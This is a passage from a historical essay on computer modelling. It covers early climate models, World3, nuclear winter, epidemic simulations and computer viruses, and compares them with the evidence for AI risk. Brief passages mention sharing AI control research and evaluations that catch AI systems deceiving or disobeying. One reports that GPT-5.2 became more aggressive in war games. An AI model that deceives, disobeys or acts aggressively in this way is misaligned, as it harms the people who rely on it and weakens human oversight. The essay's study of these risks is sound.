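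The evidence points to real competition to build and sell capable AI, but it does not yet show that the Chinese government is racing to superintelligence. A policy that works whether or not it is racing is therefore more valuable than one that depends on guessing correctly. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States put avoiding disaster ahead of winning.

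Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing research on how to keep AI under control. Their precedent is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon. The United States shared information about these locks with the Soviet Union during the Cold War, because Americans were also safer if nobody could fire a Soviet weapon without permission. AI is a harder case because a method that makes a system easier to control can also make it more useful to an army.

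## Computer models of a damaged planet

The strategists who developed the theory of first and second strikes measured the damage from a nuclear war in blast, heat and radiation. Until the early 1980s, almost none of them considered the smoke, which might block enough sunlight to ruin harvests in countries that no bomb had hit. Nobody had seen this happen, and in the 1960s nobody could identify a warming that was clearly due to carbon dioxide. Both became specific dangers, with predicted temperatures and dates, largely because people calculated them on computers.

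### Warming before the computer

Arrhenius did his calculations by hand. He divided the Earth into bands of latitude and calculated in 1896 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the world by 5 to 6 °C, as Edwards (2011) recounts in *History of climate modeling*. He later revised this figure to 4 °C. Other scientists soon rejected the theory. Measurements by the Swedish physicist Knut Ångström seemed to show that water vapour already absorbed the heat that extra carbon dioxide would have trapped.

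Guy Callendar, an English steam engineer, revived the theory in 1938 with better measurements and a model that split the air into twelve layers. He also averaged the records of nearly 150 weather stations by hand and found that the world had warmed. Neither he nor Arrhenius was alarmed. Arrhenius looked forward to better climates in colder countries, and Callendar thought the warming would hold off the next ice age.

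In 1958, the American chemist Charles David Keeling began to measure carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii. He found about 315 parts per million, and the figure rose every year. He used an infrared gas analyser and needed no simulation to show that the gas was building up in the air, but his measurements could not show how much warming would follow.

That number was still disputed. In 1963, the physicist Fritz Möller found that small changes in his assumptions produced very different amounts of warming. He called the carbon dioxide theory "very questionable", according to Mitchell in *How a 1967 study greatly influenced climate change science*.

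### From shock waves to weather

The equations for calculating the weather were already half a century old. During the First World War, the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson tried to solve them by hand on a grid. His only test produced a change in air pressure 150 times larger than the real one, and meteorologists gave up on the method for two decades.

After the Second World War, von Neumann took up weather forecasting as a test for computers and persuaded the meteorologist Jule Charney to lead the project. The US Navy paid for the work. The Princeton computer was not ready, so in March 1950 five meteorologists went to an army ballistics laboratory in Maryland to use ENIAC, a 30-ton machine with 18,000 valves. They worked for 33 days and nights and punched about 100,000 cards, according to *The ENIAC Forecasts* (Lynch, 2008).

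ENIAC could not handle the full equations, so the team used a single one. That equation treats the atmosphere as one flat layer in which each parcel of air keeps its total spin as it moves, including the spin from the Earth's rotation. The team applied it to a grid of 19 by 16 points, roughly 700 kilometres apart near the pole. Each 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to make. Von Neumann estimated that one person with a desk calculator would have needed five years.

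When Lynch recreated the four forecasts, three were no more accurate overall than a forecast that the weather would stay the same. The forecasts did better at predicting where pressure would change steeply from place to place, which matters most for wind. Still, meteorologists were impressed that such a crude equation worked at all. Within two years, the Princeton machine could make the same forecast in five minutes.

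Weather modeling drew partly on the skills of people who had worked on bomb design. In *Numerical Integration of the Barotropic Vorticity Equation* (1950), Charney, Fjørtoft and von Neumann thanked "Mrs. K. von Neumann" for teaching them to code for ENIAC and for checking their final program. History of Information reproduces the passage in *Jule Charney, Agnar Fjörtoff & John von Neumann Report the First Weather*. Klára von Neumann, John's wife, had learned the job through weapons work, coding simulations of neutrons in bombs for Los Alamos on the same machine in 1948.

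A forecast starts from today's weather, but Norman Phillips, at Princeton, wanted to know whether physics alone would produce the general pattern of the winds. His 1955 model, published the next year, represented the Earth as a cylinder, with the air at two heights above each of 272 points, according to the computer scientist Easterbrook. The computer had about one kilobyte of main memory. Phillips started with still air, let it heat and cool for 130 simulated days, and then ran the model for another 31. A jet stream and belts of wind much like the real ones formed. Von Neumann was impressed enough to start a research programme on what he called the "infinite forecast".

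Cecil Leith moved most directly from nuclear weapons to climate modeling. He had worked on the Manhattan Project and then simulated nuclear explosions at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory. *At the dawn of global climate modeling* (Hamilton, 2020) reports that Leith expected a ban on nuclear tests to curtail weapons research and wanted another use for his skills. Livermore's director, Edward Teller, encouraged him. By the end of 1960, Leith had a model in which water evaporated, travelled and fell as rain, apparently the first of its kind. But he published almost nothing about it and abandoned it around 1965, so it had little effect on later models.

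Those later models, known as general circulation models, work in roughly these steps:

1. The program divides the atmosphere into boxes, stacked in layers over a grid that covers the globe.
2. Each box gets a starting temperature, pressure, wind and humidity.
3. The program uses the laws of motion and the conservation of mass and energy to calculate what passes between neighbouring boxes in the next 10 to 15 minutes.
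4. Clouds and other things too small for the grid get simpler formulas that estimate their average effect on a box.
5. The program updates every box and repeats the calculation. A century in steps of 15 minutes takes about 3.5 million rounds.
6. Researchers average the simulated weather to get a climate. They then run the model again with, for example, twice the carbon dioxide, and compare.

Small errors in a model's starting conditions make its day-by-day weather forecasts useless after a couple of weeks. They matter much less in a climate simulation, because averages over decades hardly depend on the exact starting conditions. Edwards calls the formulas in the fourth step the hardest part of climate modelling and a source of considerable controversy.

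### Doubling carbon dioxide

The estimate that answered Möller came from a much simpler model. The simplest of all treats the Earth as a single point that radiates as much energy as it absorbs:

S(1 − a) ÷ 4 = σT⁴

S is the strength of sunlight (1,361 watts per square metre), a is the share of it that the Earth reflects (about 0.3), σ is a physical constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. Solving for T gives about 255 K, or −18 °C. The real surface averages about 15 °C because the atmosphere traps heat. Doubling the carbon dioxide traps roughly another 3.7 watts per square metre, which would warm the Earth by about 1 °C if nothing else changed.

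Other things do change, however, and Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald worked out the most important of them in 1967. They worked at a US government laboratory that had grown out of the Princeton weather project. Their model was a single column of air that stood for the average of the whole planet. Jeevanjee, Held and Ramaswamy (2022), in *Manabe's Radiative–Convective Equilibrium*, credit its success to three ingredients that none of seven earlier papers had combined:

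- It calculated in detail how water vapour, ozone and carbon dioxide absorb radiation.
- It let warm air rise. Whenever the temperature fell by more than 6.5 °C per kilometre of height, the program mixed the layers, so the surface and the lower atmosphere warmed together.
- It kept relative humidity constant. Warmer air can hold more water vapour, so the amount of vapour rose with the temperature and trapped still more heat.

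In the model, doubling carbon dioxide from 300 to 600 parts per million warmed the surface by 2.36 °C, and halving it cooled the surface by 2.28 °C. The upper atmosphere cooled when carbon dioxide rose. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Carbon dioxide heats the atmosphere* (2021) points out that a brighter sun would have warmed the whole atmosphere, so researchers could test whether carbon dioxide or the sun was causing the warming. Satellites later detected the cooling in the real upper atmosphere.

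When Manabe and Wetherald held the amount of water vapour fixed, the same doubling gave only 1.33 °C. The difference behaves like a chain reaction with a k of about 0.44. Each degree of warming adds enough vapour for another 0.44 of a degree, which adds another 0.19, and so on. Since k is below 1, the series adds up to a finite total, 1.33 ÷ (1 − 0.44), or about 2.4 °C. (The comparison is a later analogy. Climate scientists did not get the idea of feedback from reactors.)

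The estimate has held up well, partly through luck. For a sky without clouds, the model gave 2.92 °C, close to today's central estimate of 3 °C. It left out changes in clouds and ice that add to the warming, but Jeevanjee and colleagues note that errors in its treatment of radiation happened to make up for them.

In 1979 Charney, who had led the ENIAC forecasts, chaired a US National Academy of Sciences committee that compared newer models. The committee estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by 3 °C, give or take 1.5. Arrhenius had calculated a figure not far from this by hand, so scientists hadn't needed computers to discover global warming. Computers gave them reasons to prefer one estimate to another and helped them find out which assumption an estimate depended on.

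### Fallout as a tracer

Modellers also needed to know how air moves round the real planet, and nuclear tests helped them find out. In 1949, the US Weather Bureau began Project Gabriel, a secret study of weapons and weather, according to *The Atomic Origins of Climate Science* (2017). The United States and its allies set up a worldwide network to monitor radioactive dust. A book excerpt on the history website Bunk describes scientists who were more pleased than worried by what the network found. Before the tests, only rare events such as the eruption of Krakatoa had put enough recognisable material into the air for anyone to follow it round the world.

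Military planners had their own reasons to study the climate. The Soviet Union spent more than a decade studying how to turn rivers southwards with hundreds of nuclear explosions. Stephen Lukasik of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, feared that less fresh water in the Arctic Ocean might alter the world's climate. He responded by starting a programme of climate research, according to another excerpt on Bunk.

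The weapons laboratories now use their supercomputers to study climate change. *Nuclear weapons' surprising contribution to climate science* (2012), summarising Edwards's history, points out that this has benefited both the science and the laboratories, which would otherwise have found it harder to justify their budgets after the Cold War. The models can be checked independently of that motive, and university groups that don't design weapons get similar results.

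Edwards (2010) argues in *A Vast Machine* that "without models, there are no data". Weather stations are close together in Europe and far apart in the oceans, and over a century people move them, replace the thermometers and change the hour of the reading. Calculating one temperature for the world requires correcting for these changes and filling the gaps, and those corrections are also a model. By this definition, Callendar was already using a model when he averaged his stations' readings. The claim is right about global temperature and answers critics who want to wait for data free of models. It fits Keeling's measurements less well, because carbon dioxide mixes so thoroughly that one good instrument on a mountain comes close to measuring the whole atmosphere.

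### *The Limits to Growth*

Climate models use physical laws to calculate how the atmosphere behaves. In 1972, *The Limits to Growth* used a computer to simulate population, industry and food production, for which no such laws exist.

The modelling method came from Jay Forrester, who had directed the building of the SAGE air-defence computers. He moved to MIT's business school in 1956 and applied what engineers knew about feedback to companies and then to cities. In 1970 he met the Club of Rome, a private group of industrialists and scientists worried about the future of the world, and sketched a model of the whole planet on the flight home. A team under his younger colleague Dennis Meadows expanded it into World3. Donella Meadows was the lead author of the book, *The Limits to Growth*. Forrester's career is a documented link between nuclear defence and environmental forecasting, though he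 brought only a way of thinking from the air-defence program.

World3 consists of stocks and flows. A stock is an amount that builds up or runs down, such as population, factories or pollution. A flow changes a stock. Births and deaths are flows, so next year's population is this year's plus births minus deaths. Feedback occurs when a stock affects its own flows. A larger population has more children, which speeds up its growth, but it also has less food per person, which slows it down.

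If growth slows late, the result is overshoot, which is growth beyond the level that can last. Suppose industry grows by 3 per cent a year and its pollution takes 24 years to do harm. By the time the harm becomes intolerable, industry is twice as large as when it released the pollution responsible, and the pollution released since then will cause worse damage for another 24 years.

The team ran World3 from 1900 to 2100 under different assumptions:

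| Assumption | Result in the model |
|---|---|
| Past trends continue | Resources become scarce and costly. Industry shrinks, food production follows, and population falls during the twenty-first century. |
| The world has twice the resources | Industry grows for longer, until pollution causes the collapse. |
| Ample energy, pollution controls, better farming and reliable birth control | The decline comes later, but growth still ends before 2100. |
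| Population stops growing in 1975 and industrial capital in 1990, and people also recycle resources and control pollution | The model settles into a steady state. If only the growth stops, the steady state is temporary because resources run down. |

*The Limits to Growth* said that these were not forecasts and that the pattern mattered, in which removing one limit led to another. The book sold millions of copies. It also printed Keeling's measurements of carbon dioxide and extrapolated them to 380 parts per million by 2000, when the true figure was about 370. The World3 model did not include climate, only a single stock of persistent pollution. A review of *A Vast Machine* by Danny Reviews nonetheless lists *The Limits to Growth* among the key events in the growth of concern about global warming.

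The strongest criticism came from a group at the University of Sussex, whose essays on the model were collected in *Models of Doom* (1973), edited by Cole, Freeman, Jahoda and Pavitt. They objected that the model lumped rich and poor countries together, relied on thin data and left out politics and prices. Their most serious objection was that it assumed exponential growth in population and industry but only occasional, one-off improvements in technology. When the group assumed instead that people would get a little better every year at finding resources and controlling pollution, growth in the model could continue. Christopher Freeman summed up the original as "Malthus in, Malthus out", after the economist who in 1798 had expected population to outgrow food.

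The Meadows team replied in the same volume that nobody can count on technology to improve steadily forever, and that it costs money and takes time to spread. The model's answer depended heavily on this one assumption about technological progress, which World3 could not settle. Later data have not settled it either. In 2021 Gaya Herrington compared the scenarios with data and found that the world had stayed fairly close to two that had barely begun to diverge, one ending in collapse and the other in a milder decline.

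### Drexler's way round the limits

The debate also pushed K. Eric Drexler towards the technologies that would later alarm people. He was one of a group of engineers, described in the historian W. Patrick McCray's *The Visioneers* (2013), who set out to prove the Club of Rome wrong. Drexler came across *The Limits to Growth* as a teenager and thought it had overlooked everything beyond the Earth. At MIT he joined the physicist Gerard O'Neill's work on space colonies, which would mine the Moon and asteroids. By the early 1980s he had turned from space colonies to proposing machines that would build things molecule by molecule.

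Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), which made nanotechnology famous, has a chapter called "The Limits to Growth". He argued there that the Meadows team had ignored technical breakthroughs, but he accepted that growth has limits, because even a civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light would run out of room to grow exponentially.

The book's chapter on thinking machines distinguished AI that can do engineering from AI that can converse like a human, and predicted that the first would matter sooner. Molecular machinery could make computers that ran about a million times faster than a brain. Automated engineers running on them would design better machinery, including better computers. This is close to Good's argument, but adds a way to manufacture what the machines design.

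Drexler then warned that self-copying machines might spread out of control and consume living things, an idea that became known as "grey goo". He called both these and thinking machines a basic threat to people and to life on Earth. He worried in particular that governments, which have always needed their citizens as workers and soldiers, might stop needing them once machines could do both jobs. Bostrom cited the book in his first paper on existential risk in 2002.

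So a computer model of the planet did influence the literature on AI risk, through Drexler. But he was arguing against the model, and he did not use a similar one to reach his conclusions about AI.

### Nuclear winter

War planners had overlooked smoke partly because they paid so little attention to fire. The sociologist Lynn Eden's *Whole World on Fire* (2004) describes how they calculated blast damage in detail for decades but left out fire because they thought it too unpredictable. In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks, who had set out to study nuclear war's effect on the ozone layer, estimated how much smoke burning forests and oil would produce and realised that it could darken the sky.

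Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan, whose initials gave their study the name TTAPS, calculated the cooling with tools from their earlier work on dust. In November 1971, the spacecraft Mariner 9 had reached Mars during a planet-wide dust storm, and its instruments showed that the dust warmed the air and cooled the ground. Sagan, Pollack and Toon studied the storm, and members of the group later modeled the dust from volcanoes and from the asteroid that may have killed the dinosaurs. They then modeled the smoke from a nuclear war.

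The TTAPS model was one-dimensional, treating the atmosphere as a single column of air, as Manabe and Wetherald's model had. In the baseline case, a 5,000-megaton war put about 225 million tonnes of smoke into the air. Temperatures over land fell to about −23 °C within three weeks and stayed below freezing for months. Much smaller wars, in one case of 100 megatons, could be nearly as bad if they burned cities.

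The 1967 model worked because rising air normally ties the surface temperature to that of the air above. In a nuclear winter, thick smoke absorbs sunlight high up, so the upper air warms while the ground cools, and almost all the mixing stops. Jeevanjee and colleagues describe this as perhaps the most dramatic exception to the rule.

Weapons laboratories also studied nuclear winter. A history reposted by the blogger ohomen171 (2024) mentions an internal Livermore study from August 1983, months before TTAPS appeared in *Science*. Michael MacCracken, who had developed a two-dimensional version of Leith's model as his student, wrote one of the laboratory's early estimates. In Moscow, Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov simulated the aftermath of a nuclear war using a three-dimensional model with a coarse grid, derived from one at the University of California.

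The result mattered for deterrence because nuclear winter would harm the attacker even if a first strike completely disarmed its enemy. The usual calculation of whether to strike first counts only the harm from retaliation.

### Nuclear autumn and after

The TTAPS group acknowledged that its one-dimensional model left out oceans that release stored heat, winds that carry the heat inland, and patches of clear sky. When Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider put smoke into a three-dimensional model at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, the cooling was much smaller and shorter. In *Foreign Affairs* in 1986, they suggested that "nuclear fall" was a better description than "nuclear winter". They still expected serious damage to harvests, since a few cold nights in the growing season can destroy a rice crop.

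Many people took this to mean that nuclear winter had been refuted, but later models supported part of it. The models of the 1980s could simulate only weeks or months and did not extend high enough into the atmosphere. In 2007, Alan Robock, Luke Oman and Georgiy Stenchikov used a modern climate model in which sunlight heated the soot and lifted it high into the stratosphere, where no rain could wash it out. With 150 million tonnes of soot, the model's global average temperature, oceans included, fell by 7 to 8 °C and was still about 4 °C lower ten years later. A companion study of a war between India and Pakistan, with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs and 5 million tonnes of soot, found cooling of 1.25 °C. In 2017, satellites recorded smoke from Canadian forest fires rising through the stratosphere, which Schiff cites as supporting evidence in *Nuclear Winter Update*.

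The dispute has since moved from the climate to the fires. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated a burning city and found that very little soot reached the stratosphere, so a regional war would barely change the climate. Robock and others replied that the Los Alamos team had chosen an area with too little to burn. A 2020 Livermore study found that the amount of fuel on the ground could determine which of the two results occurs.

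The amount of soot that reaches the stratosphere equals the area burned, times the fuel on each square metre, times the share of fuel that becomes soot, times the share of soot that rises high enough. If each of these four numbers could be half or double the best guess, then even before anyone runs a climate model, the amount of soot could be anywhere from a sixteenth of the best guess to sixteen times it.

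The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review ordered by the US Congress, follows the whole chain from detonation to famine. The committee found that earlier studies had often assumed tens of thousands of large warheads, more than exist today, and that some had assumed countries would fire everything they had, when about half is more likely. It proposed four standard cases for future work: 2,000 warheads, 400, 150 and one. It also found that researchers know little about how much fuel modern cities contain, how rubble burns and how much soot rain removes. Uncertainty is greatest about the fires and how societies would react, and it accumulates from one link in the chain to the next.

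The committee ran no models and gave no temperature for any of its four cases, so its report neither confirms nor refutes nuclear winter. The committee recommended that several groups run their models on the same inputs to show how the models differ. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes scientists as still divided. The effects of soot in the stratosphere are much better understood than the amount that would get there.

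### What AI has in place of a physical model

The idea of an AI catastrophe did not come from a comparable model. Butler reasoned from evolution, Turing drew an analogy with an atomic pile, Good argued from neural networks, and Wiener argued from a checkers program. Critics can test a nuclear winter model by halving the soot and running it again, but they have to dispute Good's argument through its premises, such as what goals a machine would have, for which there is no accepted equation.

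This means that estimates of AI risk lack a check that climate estimates have. The danger could still be real, just as smoke would have blocked sunlight in 1965, when nobody had calculated the effect. Several kinds of research now offer substitutes for that check.

Scaling laws look the most like physics. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish, Henighan and colleagues, 2020) found that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, falls smoothly as training grows. The loss is roughly proportional to C^−0.05, where C is computing power, so ten times the computing power cuts it by about 11 per cent. OpenAI later used the approach to predict the loss of GPT-4 from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. But a scaling law is a curve fitted to results, with no accepted theory behind it comparable to the conservation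 of energy. It also predicts only loss, which nobody knows how to convert into a probability that a system will deceive its users.

The growth models of Cunningham and colleagues and of Burtsev address one step in the argument for catastrophe, the step from better AI to faster research. They resemble World3 more than a climate model, because they too consist of feedback loops whose strengths are estimated from thin data. A plausible change in one number can turn slow progress into an explosion. The Sussex group complained that World3 gave technology too little power to improve itself. A critic of the AI models could complain that they give it too much, and the remedy in both cases is to measure that effect better. Even a perfect growth model would estimate only how fast AI might improve, not whether people could still control it.

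Evaluations test AI systems directly. A laboratory can run the same system thousands of times, change one instruction and compare the results, whereas climate scientists have only one Earth and cannot rerun it with more carbon dioxide. Such tests can catch a system disobeying or deceiving, which is better evidence than any simulation. But the setting affects the behaviour, as when GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive in Payne's war games with deadlines, and the systems people fear most do not exist yet. Test scores that climb with each new system are therefore most like Keeling's measurements on Mauna Loa, in that they show something is rising but researchers still have to work out what it will do.

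## Epidemic simulation and preparedness

Nobody can forecast the next pandemic in the way that climate researchers can estimate how much warmer the world will be in 2050 if emissions stay high. Governments try to prevent pandemics, for example by vaccinating poultry against bird flu, but they can't insure against them in the ordinary way, because there have been too few to calculate a premium. Insurers can calculate one for fire because past fires are a good guide to future ones. If fire destroys one house in 1,000 every year, an insurer can charge each owner a thousandth of the value of the house, plus its costs, and expect to break even.

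Preparedness planners assume that prevention will sometimes fail, so they ask whether there would be enough vaccine and hospital beds, and who would be in charge. In *Preparing for the Next Emergency*, the sociologist Andrew Lakoff (2007) argues that preparedness applies where insurance does not work, because nobody can calculate the probability of a potentially catastrophic event.

### From nuclear attack to smallpox

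Patrick Roberts notes that the first American agencies for emergency preparedness arose from fear of nuclear attack. *Vital Systems Security* (Collier and Lakoff, 2015) traces part of the thinking behind them back to the early twentieth century, when planners noticed how much daily life had come to depend on electricity, water and transport.

The hydrogen bomb made this dependence more alarming, and planners began using computers to calculate it. By the mid-1950s, the Office of Defense Mobilization had computer tapes that listed about 20,000 factories and the American population in 25,000 places, according to Limn's *System Vulnerability and the Problem of National Survival*. Its staff used a computer to simulate attacks and add up the damage. These totals missed a lot, because a surviving factory is useless without its suppliers. Walmer Strope, an analyst at a Navy laboratory, gave the example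 of a dry dock that could withstand a blast of 50 pounds per square inch but drew its power from a plant that could withstand only 5. By the early 1960s, planners could look for such weak points across the whole country with a program that linked thousands of economic activities.

Herman Kahn, who imagined the Doomsday Machine, contributed the scenario, in which planners wrote out a nuclear war step by step and played it through to find out what would go wrong. In an essay on Hurricane Katrina for the US Social Science Research Council, Lakoff describes how people who planned for floods and fires borrowed such techniques from civil defence. President Carter's administration merged civil defence and disaster planning in the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which practised "all-hazards planning" on the theory that earthquakes, industrial accidents and enemy attacks all call for early warning,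 coordination and clear public information. *The generic biothreat or, how we became unprepared* (Lakoff, 2008) traces the spread of these techniques to public health.

The best-known result was Dark Winter, an exercise that several research centres staged near Washington on 22 and 23 June 2001. Former officials played the National Security Council, with the former senator Sam Nunn as president, and learned that smallpox had broken out in Oklahoma City. In 13 simulated days it spread to 25 states and 15 other countries, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*. The players had 12 million doses of vaccine. They argued over who should get them and whether the president should take command of the National Guard from the states. Near the end, the vaccine was running out and there were some 16,000 cases and 1,000 deaths, according to CIDRAP News' *In simulated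 smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002).

RAND's political games of the 1960s had included a team that played the enemy. In Dark Winter the only opponent was nature, as Lakoff, in *Unprepared*, points out, and the players could not have won. The designers studied 34 European outbreaks and took their rate of spread from Yugoslavia in 1972. They chose it because it would produce a cascading crisis, not because it was the most likely. (The real Yugoslav outbreak ended after about 175 cases, because the government imposed quarantines and vaccinated almost everyone.)

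The size of an epidemic depends heavily on how many people each case infects. The organisers' page states that smallpox victims in past European outbreaks could infect 10 to 20 others. Later in 2001, Raymond Gani and Steve Leach estimated in *Nature* that the average was between 3.5 and 6. One case leads to 1,000 cases in the third generation if each infects 10 people, but to 125 if each infects 5.

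Dark Winter's death toll is therefore a poor guide to a real attack, and the exercise provided no evidence about how likely one was. But the vaccine shortage was real and would have mattered even if the disease had spread much more slowly. Nunn told Congress that "our lack of preparation is a real emergency". The organisers also briefed Vice President Cheney, and federal money for biodefence rose quickly after someone posted anthrax to journalists and senators that autumn. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, then paid RAND to design and run exercises across the country. This is a documented influence of nuclear planning on epidemic preparedness, since RAND had worked on nuclear planning and was now training health officials in a method it had helped to develop.

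### Simulating one person at a time

Dark Winter's epidemic followed a script. The usual way to calculate one dates from 1927, when William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick in Edinburgh divided a population into people who are susceptible, infectious or recovered. In the simplest version,

new infections per day = β × S × I ÷ N

S and I are the numbers of susceptible and infectious people, N is the whole population, and β is the number of people one patient would infect per day if everyone were susceptible. Multiplying β by the number of days a patient stays infectious gives R0. The model is simple enough to work through with pencil and paper, but in it each person is equally likely to meet any other. It contains no schools, so a planner can't use it to estimate the effect of closing them.

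An agent-based simulation represents each person separately. Glass, Glass and colleagues (2006), in *Targeted Social Distancing Designs for Pandemic Influenza*, describe one for a small imaginary town. Robert Glass worked at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and one of his three co-authors was a teenager at a local high school. Their method has these steps:

1. The program creates 10,000 people whose ages and households match the US census.
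2. It links them to each other. A teenager has links to everyone at home, to four classmates in each of six classes, and to relatives, friends and strangers. Each link has a frequency, such as six contacts a day at home.
3. It infects ten adults at random.
4. For each link from an infectious person, it draws a random time for the virus to cross. The virus crosses only if the person is still infectious by then. If crossing would take four days on average and the infectious stage lasts one day on average, the chance is 20 per cent.
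5. It moves each infected person through the stages of influenza. Half never develop symptoms. Of those who do, some stay at home and meet fewer people.
6. The researchers run the program at least 100 times with different random numbers, because luck decides how the first few infections go.
7. They change one rule, such as closing schools once ten people have symptoms, and run it all again.

They first adjusted the virus so that it infected about half the town, as in the 1957 pandemic, and then tried different measures. Compliance was 90 per cent except in the last row.

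| Measure | Average number infected | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,018 | |
| Schools close | 3,916 | −22% |
| Schools close, but children and teenagers have twice as much contact with everyone else | 5,898 | +18% |
| Schools close, and children and teenagers stay at home | 361 | −93% |
| The same, with 50 per cent compliance | 1,630 | −68% |

Closing schools could thus nearly end the epidemic or make it worse, depending on what teenagers did with their free time. Nobody had good data on how they spent it, and Glass and colleagues had built the town's network partly from their own experience, including the teenager's. *Effectiveness of Interventions to Reduce Contact Rates during a Simulated Influenza Pandemic* (Haber, Shay and colleagues, 2007) also found that closing schools would achieve little unless children met less outside school too. In its model, asking sick people and their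 households to stay at home cut illness and death by about half.

Los Alamos had already simulated traffic in a real city with TRANSIMS, a program for transport planners that worked out where each resident goes during the day. The same information shows who is in the same building at the same time, and so who could infect whom. Stephen Eubank and his colleagues used TRANSIMS to build EpiSims, which simulated smallpox among about 1.5 million people in Portland, Oregon. In 2004 they concluded that early detection and targeted vaccination could contain an outbreak without vaccinating everyone, a much more hopeful result than Dark Winter's.

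Another Los Alamos model came from the physics of shock waves, the same subject that had led von Neumann to computers. Timothy Germann and Kai Kadau simulated shocked metals atom by atom. Atoms affect only their close neighbours, so the code could divide space among many processors and pass atoms from one to the next. They adapted the code to people, and *Mitigation strategies for pandemic influenza in the United States* (Germann, Kadau and colleagues, 2006) used it to simulate all 281 million Americans. Kadau reported in *Large-scale Individual-based Models of Pandemic Influenza Mitigation Strategies* that restricting travel after an outbreak began would delay it slightly without reducing the number who fell ill. Fred Hutch's *Supercomputers simulate flu pandemic* (2006) reported that the team recommended a large stockpile of vaccine based on bird flu, even if it matched the eventual virus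 imperfectly, and the capacity to make a better one quickly.

In 2005 Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial College London simulated an outbreak in Thailand to see whether a pandemic could be stopped at its source. It estimated that three million courses of antiviral drugs might be enough if R0 was below 1.8. In *Strategies for mitigating an influenza pandemic*, Ferguson, Cummings and colleagues (2006) then examined what Britain and the United States should do if containment failed. Keeping out 90 per cent of infected travellers would delay the American peak by about a week and a half, 99 per cent by three weeks, and 99.9 per cent by six. The delays are short because infections abroad grow exponentially. In the model they multiplied by ten every 12.5 days, so keeping out nine in ten infected travellers delays the epidemic by roughly that long.

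Ferguson and colleagues also found that closing schools would cut cases at the peak by up to 40 per cent but barely change the total. Closing them can still be worthwhile, because hospitals are most likely to be overwhelmed at the peak.

Civil defence planners had looked for vaccine shortages and broken chains of command. Simulations let later planners compare measures numerically before a disease appeared, including instructions to the public on how to behave. In 2007 the CDC recommended closing schools for up to 12 weeks in a severe pandemic. *Effective, Robust Design of Community Mitigation for Pandemic Influenza* (Davey, Glass and colleagues, 2008) tested the proposed American guidance on Sandia's model. The study was for a national centre that simulates infrastructure, much as mobilisation planners did in the 1950s.

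Simulation results could seem more certain than they were. *Social contact networks for the spread of pandemic influenza* (2008) criticizes the large national models for still assuming that people met at random within each group, when real people form cliques. The modellers themselves were cautious. In a joint study published in 2008, several of the rival groups wrote that field work and experiments remained critical, Medical News Today reported.

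### The Imperial projections of March 2020

On 16 March 2020, Ferguson's group published projections for COVID-19 from an adapted version of its influenza model. Assuming that each case initially infected 2.4 others on average (an R0 of 2.4) and that nobody changed their behaviour, the model projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. Isolating the sick and shielding the old might halve the deaths, but hospitals would still be overwhelmed. The group therefore recommended measures strong enough to bring infections per case below 1, which might have to stay in place until a vaccine arrived. Britain went into lockdown a week later.

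The figure of 510,000 deaths was an estimate of what would happen if nobody did anything, which the group itself called unlikely, though critics have often treated the figure as a failed forecast. It also depended little on the simulation. The group estimated that 81 per cent of people would catch the virus and that about 0.9 per cent of those would die. For a population of 65 million, that makes about 470,000 deaths, a sum anyone can do by hand. The group did need the simulation to compare one set of measures with another, and those comparisons are harder to defend.

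Some of the dispute was about the program. After the group released a tidied version in April, programmers complained that it was hard to follow and that the same inputs could produce different results. In June, Stephen Eglen of Cambridge reran it and got results close to the published ones, so the errors people had imagined were not there. The secrecy had still done harm, and it was avoidable, since Chao, Halloran and colleagues had made their own simulator public ten years before in *FluTE, a Publicly Available Stochastic Influenza Epidemic Simulation Model* (2010).

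In 2021, Wouter Edeling and colleagues examined the program's 940 inputs and found that 19 mattered most. Uncertainty about those 19 could grow by up to 300 per cent in the output. The model also fitted later data badly. Its projections were not always too pessimistic. With the strictest measures, the March report projected fewer than 50,000 British deaths over two years, whereas the United Kingdom eventually recorded more than 200,000. However, the government did not keep the strictest measures in place, so comparing the two figures is not a clean test of the model.

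COVID-19 also cast doubt on attempts to measure preparedness. In October 2019 the United States scored 83.5 out of 100 on the Global Health Security Index, the highest score in the world (Sharfstein and Lurie 2023). More than a million Americans then died of COVID-19. *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID‐19*, Sharfstein and Lurie's paper, concludes that preparedness can't be separated from the everyday work of improving people's health. Lakoff had made a related criticism in his essay for the SSRC after Hurricane Katrina, arguing that a planner who asks "are we prepared?" checks hospital capacity and evacuation plans but has no reason to count the poor or the uninsured.

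### Computer viruses

Computer scientists, meanwhile, had been borrowing from the study of disease. Von Neumann's theory of automata had shown that a machine could copy itself, and by the early 1980s people were writing programs that copied themselves. At Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto, John Shoch and Jon Hupp experimented with "worms", programs that spread to idle computers to share out a calculation. They took the name from a science fiction novel by John Brunner. One night a damaged worm spread out of control, and by morning it had crashed machines all over the building. When staff restarted a machine, the worm got back in. Shoch and Hupp had built in a special message that stopped every copy.

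Fred Cohen, a graduate student in California, wrote a program in 1983 that inserted copies of itself into other programs. His teacher Leonard Adleman suggested calling it a virus. In each of Cohen's tests, it took over the whole computer in less than an hour. Cohen also proved that no program can detect every virus without mistakes. If someone claimed to have a perfect detector, an attacker could write a program that runs the detector on itself and spreads only if the result is "not a virus". The detector would be wrong either way, because the program would spread if classified as harmless and do nothing if classified as a virus.

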